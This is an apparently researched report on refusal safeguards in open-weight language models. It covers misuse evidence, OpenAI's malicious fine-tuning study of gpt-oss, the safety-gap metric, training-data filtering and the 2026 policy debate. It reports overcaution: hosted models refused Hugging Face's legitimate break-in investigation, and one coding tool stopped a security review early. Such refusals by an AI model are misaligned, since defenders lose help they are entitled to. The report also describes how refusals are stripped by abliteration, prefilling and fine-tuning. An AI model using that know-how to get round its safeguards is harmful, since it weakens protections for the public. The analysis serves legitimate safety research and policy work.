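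Hugging Face says advanced hosted models refused to help it investigate a July 2026 break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents because they wrongly classified the investigation as an attempted attack. The company used Chinese open-weight models instead. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that "abliterated" shouldn't be equated with "harmful". The example supports his point that refusals can block useful work, but it is weaker evidence in favor of abliteration because the news reports don't say that the models Hugging Face used had been altered.

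### Evidence of misuse

Documented terrorist use of altered models is rare. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism's October report found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using these models, apart from one extremist chatbot. LBC's headline claim that extremists strip safety controls from chatbots to help plan attacks goes further than that finding.

The exception involved a self-described Nazi who took a model with its refusals removed, gave it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a price that alludes to neo-Nazi number codes. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. The news reports don't say how many people bought access or whether anyone used the answers in a plot.

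NPR reports another possible case, in which an anonymous user in a chat room that supports Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing in the United States. NPR's source is the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation, and the report doesn't identify the model.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The total covers AI tools of any kind, so it doesn't show how many cases involved open-weight models or altered versions of them. A link to a death also doesn't mean that the attack depended on AI.

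In an earlier analysis, GNET, an academic network that studies extremists' use of technology, found no public case in which generative AI gave attackers abilities they would have struggled to get otherwise. GNET also questioned whether at least two of the three cases it examined were terrorism. The analysis may be out of date, since models have improved and Tech Against Terrorism has recorded many more cases.

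The evidence of criminal use is somewhat stronger. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models. NPR also describes a cybercriminal forum where one user wanted help getting around a model's refusals to make scam calls, and another recommended an abliteration tool. Fraud is a more plausible early use than a weapons attack because a criminal can profit from many small successes and tolerate an occasional wrong answer.

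*Guardrails Under Test* largely accepts the sceptics' argument that many predicted uses of AI remain hypothetical and that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. But it argues that an altered model on private hardware fits that preference almost perfectly, and leaves no account or log for a provider to inspect. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to use such models in future, but it isn't evidence that they commonly do so already. The small models that run on cheap hardware are also the least capable.

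The small number of known cases is hard to interpret because nobody can monitor models running on private computers. When people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, Anthropic could detect the activity and ban the accounts because the model ran on Anthropic's systems. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent hosted models. Court cases could eventually correct some of this imbalance, because investigators can examine a suspect's devices, but *Guardrails Under Test* points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people were doing months or years earlier.

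## Safety assessments that assume refusals will be removed

Copies of a new model with the refusals removed can appear within days of its release, so the original's refusal rate is a poor guide to what people will be able to do with the model. A developer can instead assume that someone will remove the refusals, and test what the model can do without them and whether it would help an attacker more than the tools already available.

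### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assessed what the model could do if an attacker removed its refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused, although a determined attacker would alter it first. The OpenAI team therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning, and kept the altered versions private. The assessment assumes an attacker who has technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

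The team got the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero with little loss of capability on tests such as GPQA. On a biology test that requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused, while the version altered for biology scored above the approximate expert score of 20%.

The team judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had already judged that its hosted model o3 was below that level. The team compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

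| Biology test | What it covers | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
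| TroubleshootingBench | Problems with unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The altered model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

The alterations hardly improved performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

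OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions behind the company's decision to release the weights. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model didn't reach High even after the fine-tuning. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. OpenAI found that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

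The first conclusion is fairly strong evidence about attackers in 2025, because few of them could have matched OpenAI's training methods, but it is weaker evidence about later attackers, who can apply new methods to the same weights. OpenAI also set the threshold and judged its own model against it, and the margin may have been small. In July 2025, the company had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If open-weight models trail the frontier by the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite, they would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026.

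Wallace and colleagues didn't alter the other open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But comparing each release only with its predecessors can miss a gradual rise in risk. If each new model is allowed to score 3 points above the best existing one, ten releases can raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and argue that developers should consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

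The cybersecurity results show that an absolute assessment can quickly go out of date. Less than a year after every model failed OpenAI's simulated network tests, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a different simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

### Measuring the safety gap

Few developers could repeat OpenAI's study for every model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper measure from FAR.AI. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

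E = compliance rate × accuracy,

and the safety gap as

E without safeguards − E with safeguards.

Compliance is the share of harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model answers. Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to such weapons and attacks. Most of the questions are harmless. The software takes whichever of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, so it can score an answer even when the model's most likely response is a refusal.

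In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from less than 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. The original 70-billion-parameter model was an exception and already complied much more often.

The table applies the same compliance rates, 5% before removal and 95% after, to both ends of the family. It illustrates the calculation and doesn't reproduce the exact results.

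| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| E with safeguards | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| E without safeguards | 52.3% | 80.8% |
| Safety gap | 49.5 points | 76.5 points |

With safeguards in place, the small and large models look almost equally safe, and the difference in their knowledge shows only after the refusals are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Removing refusals by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models, while abliteration caused almost no loss.

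The scores are not the probability of getting useful help with a weapon. A model that knew nothing would get 25% of four-way questions right by guessing, so with 95% compliance its effective dangerous capability would be about 24%. Adjusting the table so that guessing counts as zero makes the gap double, from 36 points to 72, instead of growing by about half. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions, so guessing may explain even more of the small model's score. The scores also multiply compliance on harmful requests by accuracy on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the danger if models are worse at answering the harmful requests.

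### Why sampling can't supply missing knowledge

A developer can narrow the safety gap by making refusals harder to remove, as TAR and SEAM attempt, or by reducing the model's knowledge. The second approach would still work after a user took control of the generation loop.

Changing the temperature doesn't change which of two tokens is more likely, top-k and top-p only discard candidate tokens, and prefilling adds words the user already has. These interventions can elicit an answer the model is able to give, but they add no information about which of several plausible answers is correct.

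If a procedure depends on ten details and the model considers ten values equally likely for each, the probability of getting all ten right is 10⁻¹⁰, so a user would need ten billion attempts on average. The user would also have to recognise the correct version, which takes about 33 bits of information (10 × log₂ 10) from outside the model. A refusal that fails once in 10,000 attempts is much easier to exploit, because anyone can tell an answer from a refusal.

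Repeated attempts are more useful when the user can easily test each answer, as when a program can check whether an exploit works. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They think an attacker with ample resources could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. In biology, each test may require laboratory work, so it is harder to make up for missing knowledge by trial and error.

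Real models usually have partial knowledge, which makes some values more likely than others and reduces the number of attempts needed to find the correct one. Methods that remove knowledge from a model therefore have to leave very little of it behind.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model could be kept from learning dangerous material. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text, and others on text that excluded most documents related to biological threats.

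The filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter version removes every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. In the milder version, a small classifier reviews the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restores those it considers harmless. This reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%, so the word list alone had caught a lot of harmless text. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

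To measure what the models had learned, the team used stricter versions of the WMDP biology questions. One version leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The other scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare them. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They had no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

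The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models' scores remained low after up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it soon disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text.

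These models had no refusal training, so the result can't depend on refusals that a better jailbreak might bypass. But the result didn't hold in every test. Attacks on the activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version of the questions, though not on the version that scores each answer separately. The team suspects that these attacks taught the model tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

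Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is modest in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the text used in the original training. The team accepts that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, and expects the main obstacle to be getting good data. It cites a cost of more than $200,000 to create the WMDP datasets and tests. That probably overstates the obstacle, since the figure includes writing the test questions and an attacker might collect published papers for much less. But text about the most dangerous procedures should be harder to obtain than the relatively harmless substitute used in this fine-tuning.

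The team added deliberately incorrect documents about biological threats to the training data, but this didn't improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The team thinks the false documents still made the models familiar with the subject, which may have helped them guess.

### When the user supplies the information

A model can use a fact it hasn't learned if the prompt contains it. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models then performed well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts this way, even though it protected less well than filtering against fine-tuning. Combining the two protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and an abstract in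 the prompt.

The failure matters because many models can search the web. The team replies that someone with a search tool could find the same information without a model. This argument is persuasive for the questions in the experiment, which the team designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is less persuasive for a problem that requires combining dozens of papers, where a capable model could save a novice months of study. The experiment didn't test such problems, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model would be a poor choice for them.

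### Moonshot's filtered hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot AI applied filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and to a different subject. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that prefilling can overcome nearly all of this model's refusals, so what the model can do without them matters more than whether it refuses.

Moonshot found hacking material, including tasks about finding vulnerabilities, in two later stages of training, according to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company removed it from both stages and kept the general programming material. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without these precautions scored 90.5%.

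Filtering thus raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0% but left most of the ability in place. The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, and that nobody had independently verified the results. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders couldn't check the launch figures before Moonshot published the weights. Even with the weights, they would need the internal test and the unfiltered version to confirm the effect of filtering.

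The joint UK and US assessment of Kimi K3 is a rough outside reference point for the predecessor, because K3's overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark, according to NIST.

Moonshot said it didn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim is more modest than making the model incapable of attacks, and a model can meet it while improving on every earlier Kimi. Whether a model meets it depends partly on what other companies have released, much like the answer to OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss.

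### Narrow knowledge and general skills

Moonshot began filtering later in training than *Deep Ignorance* did. The Kimi launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, so the new model started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

How well data filtering works probably also depends on the subject. Facts about a particular pathogen appear in a small share of documents, and a model can't easily work them out from the rest. But finding a software flaw involves reading code, forming and testing hypotheses, and trying again, all of which ordinary programming also teaches. Moonshot wanted to keep those skills, and reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the best hosted models. A developer can remove every document labelled as hacking and still release a model that learns it quickly from a manual in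 the prompt. OpenAI's tests support this, since gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it lacked general skills, which developers are working hard to improve.

Partial filtering can also have little effect on knowledge. OpenAI roughly halved some biology-related data in gpt-oss's pretraining. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability without that reduction, the two did about equally well on biology tests. A model that sees a fact 50 times instead of 100 may still learn it, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove nearly every mention. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may gain little by putting the biology data back. But they also say their study might have underestimated the worst case, partly because an attacker could do additional pretraining on the removed documents.

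Filtering is least suited to preventing behaviour that requires little special knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* discusses models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, some of these models were easier to jailbreak with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data, and they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune for harm. The *Deep Ignorance* team hypothesises that models learn precise facts from a few documents, but can develop tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests without such documents. A model doesn't need rare facts to write a threatening message or a fraudulent email, so removing documents about threats and fraud is unlikely to stop it.

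## What built-in refusals are worth: the arguments and the rules

Filtering the training data does little to stop people from using a model for threats and fraud, so refusals are the main protection against those uses that comes with the model's weights. Security researchers, companies and government advisers disagree about how much refusals are worth, partly because they have different users in mind.

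### Whether refusals are "effectively meaningless"

Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, is the most dismissive. He told CBS News that companies with closed models can stop users from doing certain things, but the safeguards on an open-weight model can be bypassed and are "effectively meaningless". In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* similarly called such guardrails trivial to remove and said that current techniques make it more or less impossible to prevent misuse of open-weight models.

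The experiments with prefilling and abliteration mostly support Cappos when it comes to users who try to remove or bypass the refusals. But the refusals still affect users who never try.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, that many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. On this view, refusals still govern how products behave by default, stop some casual misuse and add a little effort for everyone else. Tech Against Terrorism's October test supports the first of these claims, because Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly all of its caution after abliteration.

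The best reply is that one person can remove the refusals for thousands of others. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. (Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework together.) Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing the refusals from a large model costs under $5, which is less than half a cent per person if 1,000 people download the edited copy. Each user still has to find the copy and have a computer that can run it.

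Websites that host models could make altered copies harder to find by taking them down. According to Bengio and colleagues, this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still get a copy elsewhere. The barrier seems low for now, because Hugging Face openly lists thousands of abliterated models.

Lying to the model takes even less effort than finding an altered copy, and refusals work best against people who admit harmful intent. In the October test, users who claimed to be safety researchers got usable answers far more often than those who said they were terrorists.

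### What a refusal does for each kind of user

Tse and colleagues sort users by their ability to alter a model. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools, while skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain all of its weights, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. The table below also considers users' intentions and separates measured results from judgements.

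| User | What a built-in refusal does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user with no harmful aim | Declines most plainly harmful requests and some harmless ones | Evidence from tests of unaltered models |
| Company running the model | Gives the product a cautious default, which the company can reinforce with filters and bans | Evidence for the default; judgement about how much harm it prevents |
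| Careless person with bad intent | Usually stops a blunt request, but is less reliable if the person lies about the purpose | Evidence about the answers; judgement about how many people give up |
| Determined person with modest skill | Adds some minutes of work, or the time needed to find an altered copy | Evidence from timed removals and published copies |
| Well-resourced group | Almost nothing | Evidence from OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss; judgement about whether such groups want open-weight models |

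Cappos's description fits the company least well. The company controls the generation loop, so it can add the same kinds of filters as a hosted model's provider, and its customers can't remove them.

However, the company can weaken the refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode safety training. In the Princeton and Google DeepMind experiment, this happened with Llama 2 but hardly at all with Gemma. The refusal rate a developer publishes may therefore not apply to a company's adapted version, which needs its own test.

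The entry for the careless person has the weakest evidence, because benchmarks record a model's answers but not what people do after a refusal. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to count how many people give up, how many reword the request and how many look for an altered copy of the model. It is plausible that many give up, since small obstacles put people off in other settings.

For the largest models, hardware may be a bigger obstacle to misuse than refusals. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models requires a lot of computing power and expertise. A group with the resources to run a model with trillions of parameters can probably also remove its refusals.

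Most people who use these models probably mean no harm, but the worst harms would more likely come from determined or well-resourced attackers. Refusal training can therefore be well worth doing for everyday products and still be a poor reason to release a model that would be dangerous without it.

### Risk beyond what already exists

A third position shifts attention from the refusals to the alternatives. Bengio and colleagues define a release's marginal risk as the extent to which it increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose:

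marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. By the same reasoning, a refusal has value only when it denies someone help they couldn't find elsewhere.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a new model for harmful help, and its refusals permanently turn away 600 of them. If 500 of those 600 get equally good help from a search engine or an older altered model, the refusals have denied help to only 100 people. If the new model is far better than any alternative, the refusals have denied all 600 better help than they could get elsewhere. Refusals are therefore worth more in a more capable model, and attackers also have more reason to remove them.

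The result depends heavily on what counts as an alternative. Tse and colleagues would set the amount of scrutiny by comparing a release with the most capable closed models. A release that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards, while one well below them would need only lighter measures. But filters and account bans usually keep an attacker from using a hosted model's full abilities, so an open-weight model that is less capable than the best hosted models could still give an attacker more help in practice. A fairer baseline would include hosted models with their safeguards on and existing open-weight models with their refusals removed.

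Even with a good baseline, the risk is hard to estimate. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, as do Tse and colleagues. OpenAI's team raised the same problem in its study of gpt-oss.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because an abusive image is harmful as soon as the model produces it, whereas instructions for a weapon cause harm only if they are correct and someone carries them out. Still, the finding shows that altered open-weight models can spread well beyond experts.

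### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's answer

In July 2026, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relayed a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all of them. On 24 July, technology companies responded with an open letter defending open weights.

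Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. CBS News later reported more than 70, and the version on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250 companies and other organisations. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

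The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper to build on, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they reject prohibition, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to threats.

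The signatories also argue that closed models aren't inherently safe. Outsiders may be unable to detect a closed model's failures, and dependence on a few providers creates single points of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", and they ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to fund computing power and shared training resources.

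The letter doesn't mention refusals, and its argument barely depends on them. Competition, customer control and access for defenders would be just as valuable if every user could remove the refusals immediately. The argument about developing safeguards is easier to challenge. Open weights made much of the research on refusals possible, including the discovery of the refusal direction, but that discovery also led to abliteration. Researchers have since used the same knowledge to build defences such as DeepRefusal, which did well in its developers' tests but hasn't faced the broad range of attacks that a released model would.

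Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not they publish the weights. His second is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may pose a higher risk here because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.

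Amodei argued that forbidding US businesses to use these models would not reduce that risk, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also supports tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

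He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customer control. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop and deliver.

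Each side chose examples that suit its argument. A company can repair a software flaw within hours of finding it, so access to a capable model can plausibly help defenders in cybersecurity, but vaccinating a population takes much longer. The letter's argument may therefore hold for cybersecurity and Amodei's for biology, which would favour decisions based on what a particular model can do over a single rule for all open-weight models.

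Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can show whether a model helps to design an attack, but not how quickly hospitals or software companies would respond. He acknowledges that effective testing would have to be global and include China, which is a practical weakness of his proposal. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's own interest.

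Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder notes that most of the letter's big backers have business interests in open models, and that Microsoft and Google sell access to them. Anthropic sells only closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't make the claims false.

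### What refusals cost defenders

The July break-in at Hugging Face was already an example of the letter's argument about defenders, because hosted models had refused to help investigate it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company needed a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the hosted providers' guardrails blocked. Fortune (2026) identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

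Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and says it did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a similar problem on a smaller scale. A team asked two hosted coding tools to review the security of its own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other proposed switching to a less capable model.

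These cases are good evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate security work. They are weaker evidence about built-in refusals, because Hugging Face attributes the blocks to the providers' guardrails in general, which can include filters outside the model. They also don't show that hosted models should have weaker safeguards. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against those safeguards, and recommends that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

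SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports another remedy, a verified way for investigators to get around the guardrails. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, says the problem is that no leading provider offers one. It would let a provider help defenders without giving everyone the same abilities, though a company under attack would need to have been approved before the attack.

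An unwanted refusal is a smaller problem for someone who runs an open-weight model. Skilled defenders can remove refusals as easily as attackers can, so refusals do little to hinder these defenders and offer little protection against attackers. A hospital or small business without that skill may still lose useful help.

### What official texts say about removable safeguards

In the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Bengio and colleagues state that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They list new training methods meant to resist modification, but say their effectiveness against real attacks is uncertain. They also say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and its advisory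 panel doesn't endorse any particular regulation.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls external safeguards on open-weight models trivial to disable, and says a worst-case assessment must examine the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. It also warns that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers released the weights, even with safeguards.

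Rules that bind developers lag behind this advice. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and finds large differences in safety practice and no commonly adopted standards. Bengio and colleagues describe the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as non-binding. They report that its signatories, including OpenAI and Mistral, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU AI Office. Developers can report only the incidents they hear about once a model has been downloaded, so the Office probably learns less from these reports about open-weight models than about hosted ones.

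US policy has so far favoured openness. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions on open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the agency advised the government to build the capacity to monitor these models and respond as they became more capable.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government can get access to certain models in the 30 days before release. At a private meeting on 4 August, the White House told companies that the review wouldn't cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) says the exclusion applies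 "at least for now", and Xinhua says open-weight models might face review later if there is a breakthrough in their abilities. The White House hadn't published the framework, so these details come from press reports.

If the reports are right, the government reviews models that providers can still filter or withdraw, but exempts open-weight models, whose developers can do neither. The fact that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models would suggest the opposite policy. There are practical arguments for the exemption. The review focuses on the most advanced cyber abilities, in which open-weight models have trailed, and a voluntary US programme has little hold over Chinese developers. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. But open-weight models may catch up, and a review that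 begins only after a breakthrough could come too late for weights that are already public.

Other US measures address where a model comes from or how its developer trained it, and would apply equally to a model whose refusals nobody could remove. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open-weight models. As of mid-October, the US government hadn't put Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

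### Testing a model and deciding whether to release it

A developer needs to test a model both with and without its refusals. The refusal rate of the unaltered model is useful to a company that plans to put it in a product, but a decision to publish the weights should depend on what the model can do after someone removes the refusals. Tse and colleagues recommend estimating the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights, using methods that include fine-tuning, direct edits and merging with other models.

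They also recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer can't monitor or restrict it after release. This makes sense if the test measures the model as released, but if testers have already removed the refusals, a lower threshold counts part of the same risk twice. Some extra margin would still be reasonable, since attackers may find better methods later and the developer can't recall the weights.

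The framework sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for approved researchers.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release.

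Under the condition for the green zone, refusals play almost no part in the decision to publish a model's weights. The developer can publish them if an altered copy would be acceptably safe, and can use refusals to make the product better behaved, but a high refusal rate doesn't justify publishing if an altered copy would be too dangerous. A tamper-resistant safeguard could change this only if it survived realistic attacks, and Tse and colleagues caution that current tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

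Under the framework, the developer makes one overall judgement about the model's abilities, likely users, surroundings and society's capacity to cope, instead of testing each separately. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a company that wants to publish its model has an incentive to choose the more lenient one. Outside testers with full access to the weights would be a useful check.

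Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It says it first let approved security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues explain that a staged release lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. Staging doesn't make the refusals any harder to remove once the weights are out, so it reduces the risk only if the developer is willing to stop the release when it finds a serious problem.

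Some developers publish too little about their safety testing for outsiders to judge it. The publication Transformer reported that the documentation for DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, didn't mention any pre-release safety tests, though DeepSeek might have run some without reporting them. According to the article, the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but DeepSeek should have tested it anyway, because a developer has to recognise the first dangerous model before publishing it.

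If a developer discovers the danger only after release, the remaining defences lie outside the model. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences before producing them. This screening works the same way whether a customer got the sequence from a hosted model, an altered copy or a textbook, but there is little evidence yet on how well such measures would work against AI-assisted attacks.
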